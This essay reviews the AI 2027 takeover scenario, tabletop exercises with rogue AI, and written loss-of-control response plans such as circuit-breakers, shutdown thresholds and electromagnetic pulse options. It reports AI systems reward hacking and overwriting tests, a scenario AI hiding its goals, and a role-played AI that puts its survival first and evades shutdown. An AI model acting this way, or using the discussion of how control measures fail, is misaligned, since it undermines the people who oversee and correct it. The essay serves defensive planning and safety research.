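*AI 2027* tells one story up to October 2027 and then gives it two endings, one in which everybody dies and one in which humanity prospers. Even if everything up to that point came true on schedule, people would still not know whether a takeover was coming, because correct predictions about revenue, computing power and test scores fit both endings.

An observation supports a takeover forecast only if it is more likely in a world heading for a takeover than in one that is not. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of takeover, and thinks that progress this fast has a 60% chance of occurring in a world heading for takeover and a 40% chance in a safe one. The fast progress should raise their estimate to about 14%. Some increase is reasonable, since a takeover requires very capable systems, and fast progress leaves less time to make them safe. But even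 if all of the scenario's predictions about the pace of progress came true, they should raise the estimate only a little.

The story leads to a takeover because training gives Agent-4 goals its makers did not intend, and Agent-4 hides them. Some evidence about claims like this can be found before anything goes properly wrong. *AI 2027* cites an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system, and OpenAI caught them partly because they had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. Such findings are directly relevant to the takeover, and would be even if nobody had written the story. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was therefore slightly too pessimistic in observing that benchmarks and revenue could be graded rigorously, but that nobody can grade a claim about alignment until something goes properly wrong.

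AI 2027 describes its forecast as substantially more grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterward, and compares predicting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The earlier part of the scenario is therefore the easiest to check, but it is also the least relevant to planning for a takeover.

### What officials took from it

The scenario reached people in power. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it and was worried about the subject, according to *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report from tportal that draws on the *Washington Post*. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee whose remit includes disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project's site.

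This shows that officials paid attention, which is more than most scenarios achieve, but not that the story led to a law, a budget or an order. British ministers also had a vivid pandemic exercise and a list of its lessons, but they left most of the resulting work unfinished.

Attention can also do harm if readers draw the wrong lesson. Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview where he discussed the AI arms race between the United States and China. One reader can conclude from the story that developers should slow down before they lose control of their systems, while another can conclude that China is a few months behind, steals American models and must not win. *AI 2027* is clearly meant to teach the first lesson, since it argues that an international race leads companies to cut corners on safety. But in its race ending, OpenBrain carries on because of fear of China. If the story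 strengthened that fear among real officials, it could make the outcome it describes more likely.

Plan A is partly an attempt to give such readers something better to do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Kokotajlo expects a president to panic about AI one day, and he hopes ideas like Plan A will already be in public debate by then. This is a plausible way for a plan to become useful late, though it depends on the president's advisers remembering the plan.

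### Takeover stories as training data

Developers are likely to train AI systems on *AI 2027* and much of what people have written about it. Some researchers worry that systems trained on text about AI deceiving people and seizing power may become more inclined to do so. This differs from the secrecy problem that War Plan Orange raised, which for AI is that a system might be better able to evade a shutdown plan it has read.

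AI 2027 describes how stories about AI could influence the behavior of real systems. Early training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of author, and later training settles it into the role of a helpful assistant. A model could therefore pick up ideas about how an AI assistant behaves from fiction about AI, and the authors suggest this is why science-fiction tropes seem to turn up in real systems. They deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope that what they depict does not happen. Their denial addresses their motives, but not the objection that the text could have this effect regardless of what they intend.

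Two experiments suggest that the effect is real. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic generated two collections of fictional documents, one describing Claude, the company's AI model, as habitually cheating to get high scores and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither contained examples of cheating that a model could copy. The researchers trained models further on one collection or the other, then gave the models tasks on which they could cheat. Models trained on the first collection flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Further training like that given to commercial models removed the most severe behaviour.

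In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varied how much text about AI the models saw, and measured how often the models then chose a misaligned action. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly increased the rate, while extra documents about them behaving well reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models into assistants weakened these differences but did not remove them.

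Neither experiment shows that publishing one scenario does measurable harm. The researchers added large numbers of documents on a single theme, and the models in the second study were much smaller than today's leading systems. *AI 2027* also joins decades of novels and films about hostile machines, so its contribution is probably small, although it has prompted much further writing. Developers can also address the problem without anyone having to stop publishing, either by leaving takeover stories out of the training data or by adding many more accounts of AI systems that behave well. Adding such accounts had a large effect in the second experiment.

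## Tabletop exercises in which officials face a rogue AI

Players in a tabletop exercise have to make decisions, usually in minutes and with poor information, while readers of a written scenario such as *AI 2027* do not. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of tabletop exercises about advanced AI. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year. These took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which is less than one full-time employee usually works in a year, although the figure excludes the organisers' time.

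RAND runs these exercises because it thinks governments probably cannot deal with advanced AI mainly by making policy in advance. The effects of advanced AI could be enormous, and nobody knows what form they will take, so policy will more likely develop through a series of crises. RAND therefore puts people in an imagined crisis and records what they wish somebody had prepared.

### Robot Insurgency

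Smith and colleagues ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Between 11 and 14 players formed the mock security committee, and a RAND facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the players on events, and they discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had drawn up.

The crisis opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, after the government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown,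 and they do not communicate.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. But most of the main requests came up in all four runs, so the officials wanted much the same things as the analysts.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war requiring a forceful response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time.

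Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. Their conclusion is sensible, but the scenario made it almost inevitable, because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty. The exercise is more informative about how the possible responses conflict, since a wrong guess about the attacker could turn the country whose help the United States most needed into an enemy.

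Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre that turned out to be clean would still do some harm.

### What the players found they lacked

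Every group wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but nobody knew which ones those were or whether the government could switch off only some of them. Private companies own most of the machines, and many may be imports, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. Some players wanted physical off switches built into the machines, in case the attacker controlled the software. Others worried that letting the government turn off so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

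When the players needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the broad sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines as critical. RAND lists the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and the intelligence agencies among those it invited people from, but not Homeland Security. The government may therefore already have some of the knowledge that the players thought it lacked, and asking the relevant department could settle whether it does.

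In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Chinese officials, set up by both sides before any crisis. In each run, at least some players wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence, which could be hard to do alongside a large shutdown.

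All four groups proposed to coordinate with companies, foreign governments and the public. Smith and colleagues report that in one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications they would need for this. With little effort, an exercise can catch this kind of mistake, where a plan names the right people to call but relies on phones that don't work.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what the public should do. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might smash equipment the country needed in order to recover.

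Many players thought that an AI that had spread this far might be nearly impossible to fight. But the organisers had decided that the agents would proliferate during the week between the turns, whatever the players recommended in the first turn, so the exercise cannot show whether isolating data centres on the first day would have helped. Exercise Cygnus had a similar gap, because it began after the simulated influenza had spread.

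Requests that recur in a very different crisis deserve more weight. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already, but no AI has escaped and nobody has died. Girven reports that over six runs, players again needed a way to analyse AI threats rapidly, and also a credible way to verify technical claims. A team that could examine an unfamiliar AI system at short notice would be useful in both crises. However, the same RAND programme designed both scenarios, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if separate organisations had found it.

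### A person plays the AI

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player plays the AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes an afternoon in that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took part, including players in the roles of US president and chief of staff, and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. A facilitator guided events, but the players' choices could lead to endings other than the two in that scenario.

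Dice determined the AI's values at the start. Adler rolled an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it was not evil. He then had to plan on its behalf.

Unlike RAND's scripted agents, the AI in this design can respond to what people do. If the president orders a shutdown, the player can look for a way around it, and if he finds one, the government's side learns that its order had a gap. But Adler admits that a real superintelligence could probably devise better plans than his. A government plan that fails against a human player is probably bad, but one that succeeds might still fail against a superintelligence.

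His account also covers only one game, from one player's perspective, so it doesn't show which outcomes are common. The best source for that is an older game with a different purpose.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game about the race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, review 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted four to five hours on average.

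Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team writes up to two policy actions in its own words, such as hacking a rival or recruiting its researchers, and divides its research capacity among projects. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

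Teams research their way towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often get there on the final turn, each rolling separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a safe outcome is 70% when one team builds one, but about 34% when three teams do (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

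When teams agree to a treaty, the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply. Cheating is easier if the parties put little effort into verification. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team cheated.

Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side that was ahead to stop it from finishing. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. A score for global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

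The most striking result is that no team ever delayed deploying its finished system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. One might have expected the players to be unusually cautious, since many of them worked on AI or were training to, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

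But the result may exaggerate how reckless real developers would be, because a player who delays a release on the final turn may lose, whereas a real company could still release the system a month later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also saw teams agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached the most advanced level, and those games often ended better. They concede that such caution may be less realistic. Still, the better outcomes are some reason to settle the conditions for stopping before any company is close to winning, which is what an if-then commitment is supposed to do.

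### How much the designers put in

The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Players usually failed to act early enough under those rules, which is a useful finding. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, but the games cannot validate that alarm, because the designers already had it and based the rules on it.

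The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up the results from memory and notes. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose all of this and ask other teams to build rival games. If the losing side still attacked the leader in a game written by people who expected cooperation, the pattern would be much more convincing.

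Players' beliefs about other countries also affect the results. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more consistent. Most of them came from Europe and North America, so this is evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators nevertheless report that, over years of running the game, they have become more accepting of the idea that China might win the race. Part of their reasoning does not depend on the game. They argue that losing a race while keeping one's autonomy is better than a global catastrophe. But repeated games can make an assumption feel like experience, as the Newport games did with American officers' picture of the Japanese.

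### The American government's exercise in 2024

On 13 June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The group worked through how they would share information and coordinate during a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

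CISA did not reveal what the incident was. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that CISA official Clayton Romans said only that the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now". He told CyberScoop that part of the purpose was to agree on vocabulary with companies new to the field and introduce them to companies the agency already worked with. CISA also used the exercise to help write a playbook for handling such incidents, which it planned to publish by the end of the year.

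| Exercise | How the AI behaves | What players practise |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | RAND scripts it | Advising the president after people lose control |
| AI Futures Project | A player acts for it, with values set by dice | Making decisions as AI improves rapidly |
| Intelligence Rising | Dice decide whether it is safe | Competing and negotiating before anyone builds it |
| CISA, June 2024 | An AI-enabled system is part of an ordinary security incident | Sharing information between companies and agencies |

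CISA's exercise had the least to do with a takeover, but its practical advantage over the others was that its participants work for the organisations that would have to respond to a real incident, so the contacts they made could be useful the next day. Those contacts would also help in the early stages of a loss of control, when the first sign might be an odd security report from a cloud company. They would not help anyone decide whether to shut down a national network, because most people who deal with security incidents don't have the authority to make that decision.

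CISA treats secrecy as standard for tabletop exercises, and companies probably speak more freely because of it. But outsiders cannot find out which weaknesses the participants discovered or whether anyone has fixed them. RAND publishes what the players in its exercises lacked, but it doesn't have the authority to provide those things.

Canada's government has come closer to RAND's kind of exercise. In spring 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day of scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* records that the participants came from government, universities and business. No government appears to have publicly reported an exercise against a rogue AI in 2026, although some may have held one privately.

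### Gaps that someone can check

Readers can judge a finding from an exercise by whether anyone could check it outside the game. Players in Robot Insurgency thought the United States had no channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, no targeted way to shut down robots and no detailed response plan. Officials can check each of these by asking who would call China, what law applies to shutting down robots and where the response plan is. If they confirm a gap, the finding holds even though the cyberattack in the exercise was invented.

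Nobody can check the AI's behaviour in the same way. RAND's agents were silent, so players never had to resist an AI that offered a deal, threatened them or sounded helpful. The agents also revealed their presence by killing 26 people. An AI system seeking power might avoid harming anyone until it was secure, so the committee might never meet. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI gains control largely because people want to use it. An exercise about that danger would have to begin with good news about the AI and test whether any player objected to using it.

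Organisers can reduce the risk that lessons depend on one script by varying the AI's behaviour. One group might face an AI that attacks openly, another an AI that hides and a third an AI that negotiates. If all three groups discover that they need secure communications, that need does not depend on one script. Officials have less reason to buy electromagnetic weapons if only the group facing the open attack wants them.

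Smith and colleagues plan a related improvement for later runs, in which some players may start with better-protected infrastructure or the ability to identify an attacker quickly, and others may receive a written playbook to criticise. Comparing these runs with the originals could show whether players would use the new capability and whether it would change their advice. The organisers would still decide whether the capability worked in the exercise, so the comparison could not establish that it would stop a real AI.

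The current lists of requests also lack prices. Players could ask for backup systems for the whole food supply without saying what they would give up to pay for them. An organiser could give each group a fixed budget and make it choose among its requests, which would show roughly how the group ranks them.

### Effects on later decisions

No published study of the RAND, AI Futures or Intelligence Rising exercises appears to have measured whether officials make better decisions after playing. Evidence that they do would be the strongest argument for these exercises. At the end of Robot Insurgency, the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first responses, but the published results do not cover what players did after returning to their jobs.

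Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that playing Intelligence Rising can greatly change what people believe about AI, and that players become humbler about their plans. They describe these as impressions formed during and just after games, and promise a separate study based on surveys and interviews. Their list of the groups that arranged games includes AI companies, think tanks, insurers and students, but has no category for governments. Even a large change in these players' beliefs would therefore be weak evidence about how the game affects officials. The game might also make players' beliefs less accurate, since imagining a future in detail can make people overestimate its probability.

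An organiser could test whether these exercises change what officials do. If 60 officials wanted to play, the organiser could choose 30 at random to play now and have the others play a year later. Before the second group played, someone could compare how many people in each group had updated an emergency contact list, asked for legal advice on a shutdown or put money into a backup system. The numbers would be small, and colleagues might share what they had learned, but the comparison would be better evidence than asking players whether they found the exercise useful.

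It would be easier to check whether anyone has supplied what the players asked for. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks, and most are specific enough for an official to say whether the government has them. A similar check in the inquiry into Britain's response to Covid-19 revealed a lot, but it came too late to improve that response.

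## Written response plans for loss of control

Players in Robot Insurgency wished that somebody had written playbooks before the crisis, and a small group of researchers has begun to draft them. The main attempt is a 61-page RAND report by Somani and colleagues, published in July 2025. Later work has graded loss-of-control incidents, matched measures to each grade and examined last resorts. Most of this work is still a framework for writing a plan, which sets out the decisions officials would face but leaves others to fill in the names, laws and phone numbers.

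### Detection, escalation and containment

Somani and colleagues divide the response into three stages and find a gap at each. Suppose again that an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers in three countries. Someone must first detect it. Governments and developers have not agreed which abilities make loss of control possible or which warning signs matter most, so the company renting out the servers may mistake the agent for a customer with unusual usage. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A model may also behave differently in use than in tests, and people can modify an openly available model without being monitored. RAND proposes a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, standard tests, more information sharing and a record of who controls large amounts of computing power.

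Once the company is worried, it has to decide whom to tell and how urgently. Without an agreed threshold for an emergency, the server company, the developer and a government agency could each reasonably wait for one of the others to act. Somani and colleagues want developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly. They ask governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who disclose dangers. These steps cost little compared with building testing laboratories for a pandemic, and outsiders could check within a year or two whether anyone had taken them.

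The report has least to offer on containment, the last stage. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and better methods depend on advances in AI safety that researchers have yet to make. Only two of the five recommendations for this stage address containment itself: developers should prepare fast, flexible measures, and researchers should study the problem further. The other three concern safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe), protecting model files from theft, and improving safety culture. These might keep an agent from escaping but would do little to contain one that has already escaped.

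An official who followed RAND's advice would hear about the agent sooner and know whom to call, but would still have few ways to stop it.

### Three ways to grade an incident

Researchers have proposed several scales for setting thresholds. The Loss of Control Playbook by Stix and colleagues grades outcomes, from deviation to strict loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology has a scale based on evidence, in which Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment by an AI system and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

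Gruetzemacher grades responses by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by closing a cloud company's servers across a region, cutting parts of a network or disabling robots. In Class 2, governments shut down infrastructure such as electricity over wide areas and accept catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

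On the first day of an incident, an official has to choose a response based on partial evidence and can only guess at the outcome. She would need a rule for what she may do given that evidence, but none appears to have been published. For example, she could establish that the agent had reached Level 4 and still not know whether she may shut down a cloud region.

Most of the Playbook's practical advice is about limiting AI systems before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues ask organisations to consider where they deploy a system, what it could affect from there, and which actions they authorise it to take. They have in mind cases like the coding system that wiped a company's live database, which it could not have done if it had been allowed to read the database but not delete it.

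Their argument for also having a response plan is more original. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems in positions where a single trigger could cause loss of control. The trigger might be a system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, and a malfunction could happen even if researchers had solved alignment. They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, and they call for emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to enact. The reasoning is theoretical, and they decline to estimate how likely any particular scenario is. But small risks add up, and a constant 1% annual chance of a serious malfunction would mean about a 63% chance of at least one in a century. A society that expected to keep reducing the annual risk could be more optimistic.

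### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape. For example, many AI agents might compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow, and disconnecting them from each other stops the problem. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately works against human control and will adapt to whatever people do.

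For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, which act automatically and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. An AI data centre could have a similar device that also disconnects the system if the device itself fails. Gruetzemacher thinks organisations could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty.

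He proposes a ladder of measures against an adversary, which officials authorise one at a time, each at a higher level of government. They keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too early would return everyone to where they started. He calls this step threat neutralisation, and it may take much longer than containment. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them.

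The two approaches require opposite actions, so responders need to know early which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and admits that he does not explain how responders would tell the two apart. Officials who mistook an accident for an adversary would keep networks off while they searched for an enemy that did not exist, but the opposite mistake would be worse, because restarting the machines would set the adversary free. A cautious plan would presumably treat an unclear incident as adversarial, but then it would lose the quick restart that makes circuit-breakers attractive.

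### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of measures should become available once the damage from an incident is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but damage that has already happened is the wrong thing to count. An incident that cost $20 billion and is over requires no shutdown, while one that has cost $1 billion and doubles every day may require one at once. What matters is the loss that a shutdown could still prevent:

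*Break-even probability = cost of the shutdown ÷ (loss still to come × chance that the shutdown works)*

Suppose closing a country's networks would cost $50 billion, a real loss of control would go on to cost $1 trillion, and the shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. The break-even probability that the threat is real is then 10%, and officials who think it is higher should order the shutdown.

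The formula also makes Gruetzemacher's case for resilience more precise. If backup power and stocks of food and medicine cut the cost of a shutdown from $50 billion to $10 billion, the break-even probability falls from 10% to 2%. Officials could then act on much weaker evidence, which usually means acting earlier. This is a good argument, but officials who order a shutdown at a 2% probability would be responding to a false alarm about 49 times out of 50, and the public may not tolerate many of those.

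His rule for Class 2 is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. He wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down power over wide areas, yet he concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. Even if a shutdown killed a tenth as many people as the takeover and had only a 50% chance of working, it would save lives on average once the probability of a takeover exceeded 20%. A higher threshold could be justified because frightened officials may overestimate a threat and a hostile system might try to provoke a shutdown. But if officials must be nearly certain, they won't use the measure until it is too late.

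Gruetzemacher hopes that visible preparations would also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because its chances would look worse. This is speculative, since deterrence requires a system that weighs its chances and believes people would carry out the planned response.

He describes resilience as politically easier to achieve than a pause in AI development, and as something governments can start on immediately. This is true of some parts, such as feeding people after a global catastrophe, which researchers have already studied, although by his account no state has acted on their work. But he also wants experts to identify every route by which loss of control could become irreversible, and engineers to close those routes one by one. He admits that it is unclear which organisation could manage this.

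### Measures of last resort

Some players in Robot Insurgency suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against the AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) worked out what that would involve. He considered only the worst case, in which a rogue system has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He examined three measures, choosing only from those with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

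The first is to create such a pulse by detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground. He estimates that one detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody can know in advance how much equipment the pulses would disable. The pulses could also wreck the power supply that people would need to keep fighting. To other nuclear powers, the operation would look exactly like a first strike.

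The second option is to shut down the internet. This could slow a rogue system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but the network has so many alternative routes that some of it would probably keep working. The shutdown would also severely disrupt essential services.

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. They would do less collateral damage if they worked, but they are hypothetical, and people might lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher, one of the paper's peer reviewers, adds that such a program would probably need to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting. He thinks these programs would be more useful after containment than during it.

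Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He argues that countries should above all prevent this situation from arising. They should also coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would take great risks and probably fail. He deliberately left smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, out of his analysis.

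This is probably the clearest benefit that any of these documents has provided. A committee with two hours to advise a president would not have time to work out how many detonations were needed or how Moscow would interpret them, and it might recommend the pulse weapons because nobody could think of anything else. That analysis has now been done, and officials who know about it are less likely to be tempted by an unpromising and extremely dangerous option.

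### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for tasks that nobody knew how to do, such as recovering from a nuclear war, evacuating part of Long Island after a reactor accident, and cleaning up an enormous oil spill at sea. He called these plans fantasy documents. The planners had little relevant experience, so they relied on comparisons with familiar events, treating a huge spill, for instance, as a bigger version of a small one. The plans were little help as guides to action, but they helped persuade regulators and the public that the experts had the risks under control, which allowed the risky activity to continue.

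The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Alyeska, the oil company consortium responsible for the first response, had an approved plan that covered a spill of 200,000 barrels and committed it to getting equipment to the scene in about five hours. The barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and the equipment took about 14 hours to arrive. The ship lost roughly 250,000 barrels of oil, and crews recovered only a small part of it.

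Clarke's criticism fits plans for loss of control well, because nobody has experience of a severe case and the plans rely on analogies with stock exchanges, reactors and Cold War strategy. The comparison with exchanges is weaker than it looks. An exchange can halt trading because all the trades pass through it, but no single operator controls an AI agent's access to servers in several countries. Automatic halts can also backfire. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within the week, after investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Gruetzemacher's ladder includes a "coordinated international response", which officials would badly need, but he does not say how they would get it. He lists the missing discussion of international coordination among the framework's most significant limitations.

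Such a plan could do harm even if no emergency ever came. A developer might use it to justify releasing a dangerous system. A minister might take false comfort from it, as Britain's health secretary did from the readiness board, and see no need to regulate.

This criticism mostly does not apply to RAND, Vermeer or Gruetzemacher, who draw attention to what is missing. RAND reports a gap at every stage, Vermeer finds that his three options would probably fail, and Gruetzemacher calls his own distinction between circuit-breakers and escalation underdeveloped. The danger is that a government or company will later adopt such a framework officially and stop asking whether it works. A surprise visit to the dock would have exposed the problems with Alyeska's plan. An inspector could test a data centre's plan in a similar way by asking the night staff, without warning, to disconnect a test system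 and timing how long they take.

### An opponent that plans better

Even a well-rehearsed shutdown that staff complete in four minutes could fail if the system is far more capable than its opponents and has anticipated it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take roughly this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and therefore oppose building superintelligence at all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

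In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that a superintelligence would still have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory, so defenders don't have to outwit it. Measures such as the cryptographic locks and hand-operated power controls that Gruetzemacher lists could leave a hostile system with only methods that have a substantial chance of failure or discovery, though a takeover would still be possible.

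The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence with its own goals would also stop an obedient one used by a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power, which solving alignment would not do. This is a strong reason to investigate such defences, but it is not evidence that they would work. Physics limits what a machine can do to a lock, but the people who design the lock, install it and keep the key can make mistakes or be deceived.

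The objection is probably right about a system that is already far more capable than people and well established in the economy. It is much less persuasive about early incidents, when the system may be clumsy, dependent on a few servers and easy to identify. Jackson bases his warning about frequent incidents on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with closely connected parts, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Companies are now adding unpredictable AI agents to such systems. Jackson and a colleague described plausible incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, all well short of a national catastrophe. If he is right, responders will get practice and can revise their plans after each incident, as American officers revised War Plan Orange after each game.

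However, practice on small incidents may not prepare responders for large ones. Gruetzemacher expects the step from restricting one data centre to imposing wider restrictions to be abrupt, because a system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many. Ordinary cybersecurity teams can already handle much of an incident at a single site. A plan specifically for loss of control would add most in the middle range, where a system is beyond its developer's reach but still needs servers, networks and electricity that the authorities can find and switch off. Responders may get few real incidents in that range to practise on.

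### What governments have adopted

Drafting a plan forces people to ask whether the official who would order a data centre to close has the authority to do so, since the order is useless without it. By October 2026, several governments had included AI emergencies in plans or laws, but these mostly required companies to prepare and report.

China has gone furthest in treating AI as a civil emergency. Besides the national plan of February 2025, it has response guidelines for generative AI, which its cybersecurity standards committee issued that September. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They also apply the four phases that China uses for floods and epidemics (preparation, early warning, response and recovery). In practice, China's AI rules deal mainly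 with harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues recommend making developers test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards, which would do more to prevent emergencies than to respond to them.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with binding duties under the AI Act. It asks them to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. It also asks them to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk level they have defined, which could give authorities some lead time. The Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. That could end sales, but it would not stop a copy from running on someone else's servers.

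In the United States, California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Either limit could be too long for an agent that spreads within hours. The federal government has an AI Action Plan, but CNAS found gaps in its coverage and open questions about who has authority to do what.

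Members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, says that a mandatory kill switch has support in both parties and from some of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. According to the report, company executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the proposals politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. If they are right that politicians will then turn to existing proposals, a careful draft written now could matter a good deal even if Congress ignores it for years.

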